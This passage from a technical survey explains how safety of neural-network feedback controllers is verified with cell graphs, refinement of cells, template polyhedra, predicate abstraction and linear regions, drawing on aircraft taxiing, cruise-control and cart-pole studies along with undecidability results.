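3. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs in the region, and set the margins to the largest differences found.
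4. Use the reachability tool CORA to compute where the aircraft can go under this model, both during the step and at its end.
5. If any of the computed states lie outside the region, enlarge it and repeat the fit. Otherwise, draw the edges.

The check in the last step is necessary because a local model is valid only inside its own region. The published algorithm uses the sets from the middle of the step only for this check. The safety check would therefore miss an aircraft that left the runway and returned within a single edge, for the same reason as with unrolling. Comparing those sets with the runway's limits would catch such departures.

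The graph proved 84 percent of the state space safe for the continuous controller. At 10 Hz it proved 76 percent safe, and at 100 Hz it failed completely. The continuous controller therefore had the best result, even though it is the limit of ever higher frequencies.

However, the margins were fitted rather than proved. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to verify them with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but for about 80 percent of the cells neither tool could confirm or refute the local model. Most α,β-CROWN queries timed out, even with a 12-hour limit, and most nnenum queries ended in an error. The tools confirmed most of the remaining models and refuted a few, where the network exceeded its margin by around 5 percent. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then widened the margins by 10 percent and rebuilt the graph, which lowered the share of provably safe states only slightly, to 83 percent.

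The 83 percent figure therefore holds only if the local models are correct. If the network's output falls outside a model's margin anywhere in a region, the graph may omit a transition that the real system can make. A fault in one cell can also affect many others, because a starting cell is provably safe only if the models are correct in every cell that a path from it can visit. Most paths lead to the middle of the runway, so a faulty model there could invalidate much of the map. The study's fixed-frequency results also depend on these margins to bound the network.

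These queries were difficult partly because they compare the network's output with its input, while the standard format for verification problems handled the two separately. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues worked around this by adding connections that carry the input unchanged to the output layer. They then submitted a set of the queries as a public benchmark, which *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes.

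Verification tools can now answer these queries. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, nine tools solved all 60 queries in the set, confirming 59 and refuting one. The rules allow six hours for each set, or an average of six minutes per query. If the 60 are representative, checking one query for each of the 16,384 cells would take at most about 1,640 hours on one machine, and the work is easy to divide among several. The refuted query shows that the full check is worth doing, because the margin in that region is too small. The edges computed from that margin can't support a proof until someone widens it and recomputes them.

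## Splitting cells until a proof succeeds

An inconclusive search returns a path of cells from an initial cell to an unsafe one. If a real trajectory follows the path, the controller is unsafe. Otherwise, at least one cell on the path groups states that behave differently, and splitting it may remove the path. Counterexample-guided refinement repeats the search and splitting until it proves safety, finds a real violation or runs out of computing budget.

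### One round of refinement

1. Search the graph. If no path leads to an unsafe cell, stop with the verdict "safe".
2. Otherwise, take such a path, c₀, c₁, …, c_k. Let S₀ contain the initial states in c₀, and let S_{i+1} contain the states of Post(S_i) that lie in c_{i+1}. A real trajectory that has followed the path for i steps must be in S_i.
3. If S_k contains an unsafe state, report a violation and stop.
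4. Otherwise, find the cell where the path breaks. If S_{i+1} is the first empty set, this is c_i. If no set is empty, it is c_k, which contains unsafe states that the path cannot reach.
5. Split that cell, update the edges and start again.

*Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010) defines a failure state as a cell in the middle of a path that contains both states a trajectory on the path can arrive in and states with a real move to the next cell, but no state of both kinds. The first kind are usually called dead-end states and the second kind bad states. The split has to separate them, and any other states in the cell can go on either side.

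The scalar loop with the limited command illustrates one round of splitting. Above 1 it follows x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8, and states above 6 are unsafe. If the system starts between 0 and 3.4 and the cells have width 1, the graph has a path from [3, 4] through [4, 5] and [5, 6] to the outside cell. The initial states in [3, 4] run from 3 to 3.4 and move to states between 2.8 and 3.28. None of these is in [4, 5], so no trajectory can follow the path past its first cell. Those initial states are the dead-end states, and the only bad state is 4, a fixed point that belongs to both [3, 4] and [4, 5]. A cut at 3.5 separates them. The image of [3, 3.5] is [2.8, 3.4], so no edge leads from [3, 3.5] to [3.5, 4], and the proof succeeds after one split.

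It can matter which side of the split the leftover states go on. *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009) gives an example with a block of four states, of which one is bad, one is a dead end and the two leftover states are neither. Putting both leftover states with the bad one requires another split, while putting one on each side does not. For programs, whose states are the contents of memory, finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard, so tools rely on heuristics. For boxes, the usual heuristic is one cut parallel to an axis, often through the middle.

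For most neural feedback loops, nobody can compute the sets S_i exactly, so the program replaces the test in steps 2 to 4 with two partial tests. It can simulate trajectories from the initial states in c₀, and if one reaches an unsafe state, the system is unsafe. It can also propagate an over-approximation of S_i along the path without rounding it up to whole cells, and if that set becomes empty, the path is spurious. If neither test gives an answer, the program splits a cell anyway.

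Finding that one path is spurious does not prove that its starting cell is safe. If the scalar loop starts at 4.2, the shortest path to the outside cell goes through [4, 5] and [5, 6]. The real trajectory does not follow this path, because its first step reaches only 4.24, which is still in [4, 5]. But its distance from 4 grows by 20 percent per step, so it passes 6 after 13 steps by a longer path that repeats the self-loops of both cells. Simulations should therefore run for much longer than the shortest path suggests.

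### Which edges change

Splitting a cell c into two halves affects only the edges that start or end at c.

- **Edges out of the halves.** The program computes an image for each half, which takes new queries to the network verifier.
- **Edges into the halves.** Every predecessor of c has an image that touches c, but that image may touch only one of the halves. If the program has stored the image, it can check this without the verifier.
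- **Edges between the halves.** If c had a self-loop, the program checks each half for an edge to itself and to the other half.

In the example, [4, 5] is a predecessor of [3, 4] because its image, [4, 5.2], starts at 4. After [3, 4] is cut in half, [4, 5] has an edge to [3.5, 4] but none to [3, 3.5]. A program that recomputed only the halves' outgoing edges would leave them with no edges from the rest of the graph, and it could then report an unsafe system as safe.

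A cell's incoming edges can be the main reason to split it. *SceneChecker* (2020) verifies hybrid systems by merging modes that are symmetric copies. A merged mode inherits the incoming transitions of all the originals, so it can start from more states, which may produce spurious counterexamples.

With a fixed time step, splitting a cell cannot add a path to an unsafe cell if the computed image of each half lies inside the computed image of the whole. Any path through the smaller cells then corresponds to a path through the larger cells they came from. Some verifiers compute bounds heuristically and may return a looser bound for a half than for the whole. Intersecting each half's computed image with that of the whole fixes this, and is sound because the half's true image lies in both.

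Without a fixed time step, splitting cells can make the analysis less precise. *Termination Analysis of Safety Verification for Non-linear Robust Hybrid Systems* (She, 2011) uses boxes that a trajectory leaves whenever it crosses a face. In one example, x, y and a clock t all increase at speed 1, with y and t starting at 0 and x starting between 0 and 1. With a single box, the analysis correctly finds that trajectories reach x = 2 at times between 1 and 2. After halving the box in x and y, it finds times between 0 and 2, because each small box receives only separate ranges for y and t from its neighbour, not the fact that they are equal. To keep such relations, the paper stores linear constraints that link the variables on each face.

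Uneven splitting also means the program can no longer look up cells by dividing coordinates by the cell width, which works only on a regular grid. A common replacement is a tree whose root is the whole region. Each split gives a box two children, and the boxes without children are the current cells. To list the cells that an image touches, the program starts at the root and follows only the branches whose boxes touch the image.

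Mistakes in this bookkeeping can silently invalidate a proof, for example if a split drops part of a cell. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) modelled the splitting code of a network verifier in Dafny, a programming language with machine-checked proofs. They proved that the code is correct and terminates even if the verifier returns "unknown" every time. The proof uses exact real numbers but the tool uses floating-point arithmetic, so they tested the actual code separately.

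### Choosing what to split

For the mountain car, Julian and Kochenderfer split every cell that was its own successor. This rule suits proofs of progress but wastes effort in proofs of safety. In the scalar loop, it would split [1, 2] and [2, 3] because they have self-loops, even though the backward search has already proved them safe. The rule also never finishes at an equilibrium, because any cell containing the equilibrium has a self-loop, however small the cell is.

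For safety, it is better to refine the border of the proved region by running the backward search and then splitting each deleted cell that has an edge to a surviving one. In the scalar loop on [−6, 6], the first round splits only [3, 4] and its mirror image. Halving [3, 4] adds [3, 3.5] to the proved region, the next round adds [3.5, 3.75], and each later round halves the remaining gap to the true limit at 4. After ten rounds, the graph has 32 cells and proves every start up to about 3.999 safe. A uniform grid needs 12,288 cells for the same result.

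The program must also choose which side of the cell to cut. The tool that Davis and colleagues studied usually cuts the longest side, which stops cells from becoming long and thin. Finding the longest side requires comparable units, so the program might measure each side as a fraction of the corresponding variable's full range.

Another option is to cut whichever side shrinks the image most when halved. Suppose x⁺ = 0.1x + 3y and y⁺ = 0.5y, and a cell is 2 wide in x and 1 wide in y. Its image is 3.2 wide in x. Halving the longer side reduces this only to 3.1, while halving the shorter one reduces it to 1.7. Used alone, this rule may never cut a side that has no effect on the image, even if a cut there would separate safe states from unsafe ones. A program can guard against this by cutting the longest side every few rounds.

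For controllers that choose from a list of actions, the network's outputs can guide the splitting. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, started with one cell for the whole region and kept splitting any cell in which the verifier found more than one possible action, down to a minimum size. Under their "informed" rule, the program first evaluates the network at a cell's corners. If two corners give different actions, the program splits the cell without calling the verifier, and it cuts only the sides along which the action changes. It then checks the new cells only for actions that were possible in the parent. They timed the method on networks for VerticalCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance system.

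| Rule | Other aircraft's climb rate fixed | Full problem |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest cells everywhere | 235.5 s | about 16,000 s (estimate) |
| Halve every side | 21.9 s | 2,500 s |
| Informed by corners | 5.5 s | 656 s |

The number of corners doubles with each extra variable, so Katz, Julian and colleagues suggest using the network's gradients instead when there are many variables. Tracing the borders between actions also produces small cells where both actions are safe, so the team also split cells later in the analysis, where the estimated collision risk differed widely between possible next cells. If every cell is either safe or unsafe, this amounts to the border rule.

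### When refinement must succeed

Imagine that something knocks the system off course at every step, so that x(t+1) may differ from the true next state by up to ε in each variable. Every path in the cell graph is a trajectory with jumps of this kind, where

ε = w + e.

Here w is the width of the widest cell, and e is the largest one-step error, meaning the greatest distance from any point in a computed image to the true image.

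This holds because, for any edge from c to c′, the computed image of c contains some point p of c′, and some state x in c has a real next state within e of p. The next edge of the path may rely on a different state x′ in c′, which is at most w from p because both are in c′. Getting from x to x′ therefore takes one real step and a jump of at most w + e. Repeating this along the path gives the whole trajectory, which can end at any state in the last cell, including an unsafe one. Its first state may lie up to w outside the initial set, unless that set consists of whole cells.

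Suppose that the system stays safe and inside the grid under all jumps up to some fixed size, even if it starts up to that distance outside the initial set. If w + e is no larger than this size, the graph has no path to an unsafe cell, because such a path would be a trajectory with permitted jumps that becomes unsafe. Smaller cells reduce w, and with suitable bounds they also reduce e towards zero, so a fine enough grid proves the system safe. This works even if the controller switches abruptly between actions, provided the plant responds continuously. The graph includes the images of both actions when a cell has two possible ones, but the controller actually chooses each action somewhere in the cell, so the error still shrinks.

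Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, proved a result of this kind for grids of cubes. For d variables, cubes of side δ and a map that stretches distances by at most a factor of L, they bound the jump by (L√d + 1 + √d)δ. The bound contains L because it holds for any choice of states in the two cells, not just for the state that makes the move. They also proved a converse, that every trajectory with jumps smaller than δ appears as a path in their graph.

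The loop x⁺ = 0.4x with limit 2 shows that the guarantee can require smaller cells than a proof needs. From the edge of the safe region, the state 2 moves to 0.8, so the loop stays safe under jumps of up to 1.2. For cells of width w, separate bounds on the network and the plant give a one-step error of 0.8w, and ε is 1.8w. The argument guarantees a proof if 1.8w is at most 1.2, so six cells of width 2/3 are enough. Direct calculation shows that three cells are enough, because the largest computed value is exactly 2 at width 1.5, and three cells of that width can cover the region. The guarantee requires smaller cells because ε also allows for a restart anywhere in the next cell. Here a restart cannot carry the state past 2, because the last cell ends there, so only the error of 0.8w counts.

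Jumps can also be used to quantify the problem with fast controllers. In the taxiing study, a jump of one cell per step is like a sideways push of 0.17 metres per second at 1 Hz and 17 metres per second at 100 Hz, which is more than three times the aircraft's taxiing speed.

Refinement along paths can have the same guarantee without shrinking every cell, if each round splits the widest cell on the current path across its longest side. Suppose the system stays safe under jumps up to some fixed size. Narrow enough cells keep all jumps within that limit, so any path to an unsafe cell must contain a cell above a certain width. The procedure therefore splits only cells above that width, and a bounded region allows only finitely many such splits. Splitting only where a path breaks can be quicker, but it lacks this guarantee because the break may keep occurring in cells that are already small.

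### Safe systems with no margin

She gives a simple example of a safe system that tolerates no jumps. The state starts at 0 and never moves, and only the state 1 is unsafe. Any steady drift toward 1, however slow, would eventually reach it. In discrete time, this system is the loop x⁺ = x. The state on the face between two cells belongs to both, so each cell has an edge to the next, and every grid contains a path from 0 to 1.

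The scalar loop with the limited command has such a state at 4, where the slightest upward push would eventually carry it past 6. The border rule gets as close to 4 as the computing budget allows but never includes it. Programs therefore set a minimum cell size or a time limit and report "inconclusive" when they reach it.

A margin does not help if the system leaves every bounded region. Neumann (2025), in *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems*, considers the loop x⁺ = 2x, which starts at 1 and must stay at or above zero. It would remain safe even if each step were perturbed by up to 1. But the state doubles at each step, so it eventually leaves any finite grid and enters the outside cell. Neumann handles affine systems like this one by first transforming the unbounded space into a bounded one.

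### Why no method can prove every safe loop

A piecewise-affine map divides the state space into flat-sided regions and applies a rule of the form x⁺ = Ax + b in each. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) showed in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* that such a map can carry out any computation with only two state variables. Earlier work had shown this for recurrent neural networks with many more state variables.

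The idea is to store the memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in the digits of two numbers. The machine moves a reading head along an endless tape of symbols. One number holds the symbols on one side of the head, and the other holds those on the other side. Suppose they are 0.35 and 0.72. To move the head past the symbol 3, the map takes that digit off the first number and puts it at the front of the second:

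10 × 0.35 − 3 = 0.5 and (0.72 + 3)/10 = 0.372.

Both operations are affine, with constants that depend on the leading digits, which determine the region the state is in. Similar rules rewrite symbols and keep track of the machine's internal state. The machine halts exactly when the state enters a certain region, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) state in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* that no algorithm can always decide whether a continuous piecewise-affine map on a bounded region has a trajectory from one given region to another. A ReLU network can compute any such map, and if the plant takes the network's output as its next state, the feedback loop is that map. No algorithm can therefore decide safety for all ReLU loops with two state variables.

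For these maps, an exhaustive search eventually finds a violation if one exists. If a sound method could prove every safe loop safe, running it alongside the search would decide the safety of every loop, which is impossible. Every sound method therefore fails on some safe loop, whatever its cells look like and however it splits them. For maps with one state variable, it was still unknown in 2023 whether a decision procedure exists, even with just two pieces, according to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023).

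Limits on time or precision make the problem decidable, though still hard. Bazille and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for a fixed number of steps. If the loop rounds its state to a fixed precision after every step, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Computers round numbers this way, but an aircraft's position changes continuously.

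### What a margin guarantees

The tape construction stores distant symbols in digits far after the decimal point, where the smallest disturbance would change them. Asarin and Bouajjani describe a "folklore conjecture" that undecidability comes from this sensitivity and never occurs in real systems. Several results support part of it. Fränzle's *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999) gave a method for hybrid systems with polynomial dynamics that fails only if safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Damm, Pinto and Ratschan (2005) proved that refinement terminates for robust nonlinear hybrid systems, in which a small enough disturbance does not change the answer. Ratschan's *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* (2014) gave an algorithm that terminates on all robust problems for a very general class of continuous-time systems.

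The version of the proof by She gives a box width that is small enough. Suppose a system with k variables remains safe under perturbations of size ε, and its speed of motion differs between any two states by at most L times the distance between them. If kL is at least 1, boxes of width ε/(3kL) are enough, assuming that the interval solver's error is already below ε/3 on boxes of width ε/3. For example, with two variables, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, boxes 0.01 wide are enough.

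Neumann considers programs that have access to a system only through approximations, which can be made as accurate as needed. One simple procedure computes ever tighter over-approximations until one maps into itself. Neumann proves that it terminates on every problem on which any correct method does. These are the problems whose answer stays the same under all sufficiently small changes to the system. If a starting state is safe but no bounded set around its next state maps strictly into its own interior, arbitrarily small changes can make the system unsafe. The system x⁺ = 0.4x does have such a set, since it maps [−2, 2] to [−0.8, 0.8].

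These theorems do not provide a way to predict whether refinement will terminate. Asarin and Bouajjani prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a piecewise-affine system has a margin. Refinement eventually finds a proof if the system has one, but may otherwise run forever without establishing that there is none. The definition of a margin also matters. Asarin and Bouajjani contrast their result with one by Henzinger and Raskin, who allowed small changes to whole trajectories rather than to each step and found that the problem remains undecidable.

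Ratschan argues that well-designed systems are usually robust. This argument is weaker for neural controllers, because nobody designs their behaviour state by state. But a margin of exactly zero would usually require a coincidence, and Neumann shows that an arbitrarily small change can turn any problem into one on which the procedure terminates. A very small margin is a more realistic worry. If a system tolerates jumps of only a millionth of each variable's range, the jump argument guarantees a proof only when each axis is divided into at least a million cells.

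Deciding reachability remains hard even when the margin is known. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, considers systems whose margin is at least 2^(−q(n)), where n is the size of the problem's description and q is a polynomial. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm can decide reachability for these systems using polynomial memory. Blanc proves that the problem is also PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm that was fast on every input would yield fast algorithms for every problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

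## Cells that are not grid boxes

Splitting cells produces smaller boxes whose sides are still parallel to the axes. The soundness proof does not require cells to be such boxes, so a cell can have any shape for which a program can compute the successors. One well-chosen shape can replace thousands of small boxes, but finding it is difficult. It can come from directions that an analyst picks, from logical conditions on the state, or from a neural network.

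### Polyhedra built during the search

Bacci and colleagues do not lay out any cells in advance. Instead, the analyst supplies a template, which is a finite list of directions. A direction δ gives each state variable a weight, and ⟨δ, x⟩ is the weighted sum for the state x. To enclose a set S, the program finds the largest value of this sum for each direction,

ρ(δ) = max {⟨δ, x⟩ : x in S},

and keeps every state that respects all of these limits. The result is a polyhedron with at most one face, or facet, per direction. The directions x, −x, y and −y produce an upright box, and adding the four diagonals produces an octagon. If a template omits some directions, the polyhedron may extend forever that way.

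The search begins with the initial set and computes new polyhedra from old ones. For an old polyhedron X and an action a, the program solves one optimisation problem per direction. It maximises ⟨δ, x⁺⟩ subject to four constraints:

1. x lies in X.
2. y is a measurement that the sensors could return in state x.
3. The network chooses a when it receives y.
4. x⁺ is a possible next state from x under a.

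This is a mixed-integer program, because every neuron requires a choice between two cases. For a neuron with input s and output z, the constraints are

0 ≤ z − s ≤ M·b and 0 ≤ z ≤ M·(1 − b),

where b is 0 or 1 and M is larger than any value the neuron can take. If b is 0, then z equals s and neither is negative. If b is 1, then z is zero and s is not positive. These are the two cases of a ReLU.

The same x appears in the constraints for the network and the plant, which avoids the error from bounding them separately. For the cell [1, 2] in the first scalar example, the largest successor would be the true value, 0.8, instead of 1.6. This precision requires a linear or piecewise linear plant. For sines and other nonlinear terms, Bacci and colleagues divide the inputs into small intervals and store a range of outputs for each, which brings back some error.

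Each new polyhedron becomes a cell. The next step starts from that polyhedron rather than from every grid cell it touches, which avoids the rounding that produced creeping paths on fixed grids. However, the search can keep producing new polyhedra forever, whereas a grid has finitely many cells. The search ends with a proof only if it passes the stopping test, which requires all the polyhedra from one step to lie inside the union of the earlier ones. If two polyhedra share a template, comparing their limits in each direction is enough to confirm that one contains the other.

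### Cruise control with three templates

On the cruise-control problem, boxes and octagons failed, and only a shape designed by hand worked. A simplified case shows why boxes fail. Suppose the front car starts within a 10-metre stretch of road and the controller eventually settles at a gap of exactly 10 metres. Later, the front car is between positions L and L + 10, and the rear car is between L − 10 and L. A box records only these two ranges, so it includes the case where both cars are at L and have collided, even though the gap is always 10 metres.

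A box stores these two ranges separately. It therefore includes the case in which both cars are at L, which is a collision.

An octagon also limits the difference between the two positions, so it represents the 10-metre gap and excludes the collision. But it still limits the front car's position. That car travels at 28 metres per second and a step lasts a tenth of a second, so the upper limit rises by 2.8 metres per step and no octagon ever fits inside the earlier ones.

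The custom template has eight directions, which give upper and lower limits for the gap, the difference in speed, the front car's speed and the rear car's acceleration. Its polyhedra don't limit the cars' absolute positions on the road, so once the gap and the speeds settle, the next polyhedron fits inside an earlier one and the search ends. The absolute positions can be ignored because neither the network's output nor the next gap depends on them.

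Bacci and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers on three problems, with a limit of 300 seconds per network. In the first, the controller has to keep a ball bouncing. In the last, called cart-pole, it pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright. The averages cover only the successful proofs.

| Problem | Template | Networks proved safe | Average steps until closed | Average number of cells | Average time |
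|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, noisy sensors | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

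The proofs use few cells. Cruise control has six state variables, so a grid with only ten intervals per variable would have a million cells. The template needed 610 on average. Bacci and colleagues also tried bounding the network separately from the plant, but this failed on every network.

The sensor noise was small, at most 0.05 metres for the gap and 0.05 metres per second for the speed. The paper concludes that only a few of the controllers stay safe under this noise, but the method never proves a controller unsafe. Each of the other 17 may be unsafe, or may be safe but too hard to verify in 300 seconds.

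According to the paper, the rear car in the cruise-control problem starts as little as 30 metres behind the front one, travels 8 metres per second faster and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. Even at full braking, it would gain 32 metres on the front car before their speeds matched, so no controller could prevent a collision from the closest starts. The 20 proofs cannot be correct unless one of these numbers is a misprint.

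Shorter control steps helped on cart-pole. With the same six networks, the sets closed after 0.027 seconds with short steps and two seconds with long ones. In the taxiing study, faster control made the proof fail because every step restarted from whole grid cells, which the cart-pole method does not do. Six networks are too few to establish a general rule.

The cart-pole template limits only the pole's angle and how fast it changes, so the analysis has to allow for any cart position and speed. The paper describes the network as taking these as inputs too. If so, no finite M is larger than every value a neuron can take, and the proof covers only the cart positions and speeds for which the neurons' values stay below the chosen M.

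Earlier work with fixed cells makes it hard to accept Bacci and colleagues' claim that their 2021 method was the first to verify neural controllers for unlimited time. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sun, Khedr and Shoukry built a finite graph for a robot that steers by LiDAR, a laser range sensor, with cells adapted to what the sensor measures from each place. The graph simulates the robot, so any start with no path to an unsafe cell is safe forever. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the mountain car reaches its goal from every start, and in another study that year they computed the sets for aircraft encounters until the sets stopped changing. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the 2021 method needed neither a fixed grid nor a bounded region and worked on several unrelated problems.

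Bacci and colleagues left the automatic design of templates to future work. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) reused the polyhedra for controllers that choose actions at random and added automatic splitting. Their analysis covers only a fixed number of steps.

### Cells defined by conditions

Predicate abstraction, a standard technique for checking software, defines cells by logical conditions instead of geometry. The analyst lists conditions, called predicates, such as x ≥ 3 or x ≤ y. Two states belong to the same cell if they satisfy exactly the same predicates. A list of n predicates defines up to 2ⁿ cells, but the program creates a cell only when the search reaches it.

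Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, applied the technique to networks that choose actions in planning problems. The state variables are integers with fixed limits, so the state space is finite but usually far too large to list. An action may have several outcomes (for example, a move may fail), and the graph includes all of them, just as it would include all the effects of a disturbance.

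Suppose x and y are integers from 0 to 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and one action lowers x by 1 whenever x ≥ y. From the state x = y = 1, this action makes the predicate false, so there is an edge from the "true" cell to the "false" cell. Now suppose the network chooses the action only when x is at least y + 2. The action then never leads from the "true" cell to the "false" cell, so the edge disappears.

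An SMT solver decides whether an edge exists by looking for a state in the first cell where the action is possible, the network chooses that action, and the result lies in the second cell. The formula has to describe the whole network, which makes it slow to solve. When Vinzent and colleagues gave such formulas directly to Z3, a general-purpose solver, they could build the graph in only a few cases. They therefore try faster tests first.

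1. Leave the network out. If no state in the first cell could make the move under any controller, there is no edge.
2. Include the network but let the variables take any real value. This makes it possible to use Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. If it finds no solution, there is no edge.
3. If Marabou's solution contains a fraction, such as x = 2.4, ask again with x ≤ 2 and with x ≥ 3. Continue until a whole-number solution appears or no possibilities remain.

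The third step lets the program find exact edges without using Z3 to analyze the network. The program takes only slightly longer than it would if it accepted Marabou's fractional solutions, which would add spurious edges.

The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. In one problem, a controller restacks six or eight blocks and must never leave too many on the table. The graph method proved every start safe once the predicates captured everything except the counters that record the cost of moves. For a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 starting cells safe. On a small racing problem, it proved nothing until every state had its own cell, and listing the states took under a second. On all the other problems, listing the states exhausted the 4 gigabytes of memory, and another competing method, which puts one copy of the network into the formula for each time step,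 did not get past seven steps in 12 hours.

Adding predicates makes each edge easier to check, because the solver searches a smaller range of network inputs, but too many predicates produce too many cells. The fastest runs often used an intermediate number of predicates. In some cases, building the graph took less time with the network than without it. Each test was slower with the network, but the network ruled out so many moves that the search reached far fewer cells.

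### Finding the conditions automatically

Vinzent and colleagues chose these predicates by hand. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the choice with counterexample-guided refinement. The refinement had to handle paths that fail only because the network selects a different action than the path requires.

In that case, the program has a state s that a trajectory can reach and another state w in the same cell where the network does choose the required action. It adds predicates that separate the two. If x is 2 in s and 5 in w, for example, it adds x < 5. It also works out the matching condition for earlier steps. If the previous action lowered x by 1, the condition before that action is x < 6. With both predicates, the graph separates paths that will reach x < 5 from paths that won't.

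Each round separates at least two states that previously shared a cell. Since there are finitely many states, the procedure ends with a proof or a real violation if it has enough time and memory. Of 27 test cases, it proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided after 12 hours. The safety proofs used between 19 and 128 predicates and took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours.

The search settled seven more cases within the time limit when it prioritized cells that matched the unsafe condition on the most predicates. The researchers also encoded the networks for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, which found some violations faster but proved none of the controllers safe.

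A controller may also be restricted to actions that are possible in the current state, which complicates each edge test. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) extended the method to such controllers and made it several orders of magnitude faster than a basic implementation.

Predicates can cut diagonally and ignore variables that do not matter, and the program can now find them automatically, but the user has to describe the plant with linear rules over bounded integers. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) still lists continuous state variables as future work. Individual edges might be easier to check with continuous variables, because Marabou's solutions would no longer have to be whole numbers. But refinement would no longer be guaranteed to end, because that guarantee depends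 on having finitely many states.

### The network's own linear pieces

A ReLU network already divides its input space into polyhedra, called linear regions. Each region contains the inputs that activate the same set of neurons, where a neuron is active if its own input is positive. Within a region, the network is affine, so its output is a matrix times the input plus a constant. If the plant is affine too, the program can use these regions as cells and compute their images exactly, which removes one-step error.

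In the first scalar example, the controller has one linear region on each side of zero. With separate bounds, the cells [−2, 0] and [0, 2] were too coarse for a proof because the computed image of [0, 2] reached 2.4. Treating the same cells as linear regions gives their exact images, [−0.8, 0] and [0, 0.8], and the proof succeeds.

But linear regions can also be too large, and then they need splitting just as boxes do. In the version with a limited command, the controller's slope changes only at −1 and 1, so everything from 1 to 6 is a single region. Its exact image is [0.4, 6.4], which extends beyond the safe limit of 6. The backward search therefore deletes the region and its mirror image, leaving only [−1, 1], whereas the grid of cells of width 1 proved [−3, 3] safe.

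A network can also have a great many regions. With N neurons there are 2^N possible patterns, though most never occur. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, give N^n as a better estimate of the number of regions for n inputs. Their example network, with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, has over a million possible patterns and an estimated 400 regions, but only 166 actual regions. A network with a few hundred neurons can have 100,000 to a million regions, and nobody has found a way to predict the number accurately without listing them.

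The algorithm starts in any region and moves from one to the next. In each region, it uses linear programs to find which of the possible boundaries are real faces. One or more neurons switch on or off at each face, so flipping those neurons in the activation pattern gives the pattern for the region on the other side. Because the algorithm completes one region at a time, it can stop as soon as it finds a violation, and an interrupted run still gives a partial result.

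For guarantees without a time limit, Vincent and Schwager start with a small set of states around a stable equilibrium, all known to converge to it, instead of building a graph of regions. They then repeatedly add all the states that move into the current set in one step, computing these exactly in each region. Every set they obtain this way is invariant, so if it contains no unsafe state, the system stays safe from any starting state in it. The calculation never rounds up to whole cells, so it introduces no error over multiple steps, but each further step takes more computation.

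They applied this to an aircraft that taxis using camera images. The closed loop had about 100,000 linear regions, compared with 16,384 cells in the grid that Katz and colleagues used for a similar problem. The method also requires the whole loop to be piecewise affine, so the plant must either be piecewise affine or be modeled by a ReLU network.

### Networks fitted to the plant

If a neural network approximates the plant, a proof needs a guaranteed bound on the network's error. Ye and colleagues knew only the average error in their lane-keeping study. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2022) shows how to prove a bound that holds everywhere in the region of interest.

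They consider plants that move continuously according to ẋ = f(x) + d, where ẋ is the rate of change and the disturbance d has size at most δ. They train a ReLU network N to imitate f, then prove that

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ

for every state x in the region. The network's error and the original disturbance then add up to at most ε. Every trajectory of the plant is therefore also a trajectory of ẋ = N(x) + d′, for some disturbance d′ of size at most ε. If this second system is safe, so is the plant.

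After the network has trained on a sample of states, an SMT solver searches the whole region for a state where the error is too large. If it finds one, that state and others near it join the sample, and training resumes. The process ends when the solver proves that no such state exists.

The linear regions of N then become the modes of a hybrid system, and in each mode the plant follows ẋ = Ax + b + d′. The program finds the modes by considering one neuron at a time. If the line or plane where a neuron switches does not cross the polyhedron under consideration, that neuron has only one possible setting there. This quickly eliminates most combinations of settings. For a model of a steam governor, a network with 12 neurons had 4,096 possible combinations but only 29 modes.

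The number of modes ranged from 6 to 32 across six test models. Abate and colleagues verified all six using SpaceEx, a tool for hybrid systems with affine motion. The established tool Flow* verified only two, but it was faster on both, taking 1.3 seconds on a jet engine model and 62 on the governor, compared with 215 and 219 for the neural method. Two of the models Flow* failed on contain functions that become infinitely steep at some point, like √x at zero. Flow* cannot handle such functions because it relies on derivatives, while the neural method uses only the values of f.

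These proofs cover only one to two units of time, and the plants have no neural controller. SpaceEx still has to follow sets of states through each mode, so the modes are not yet cells of a cell graph. A graph with only a dozen nodes would usually be too coarse to prove anything.

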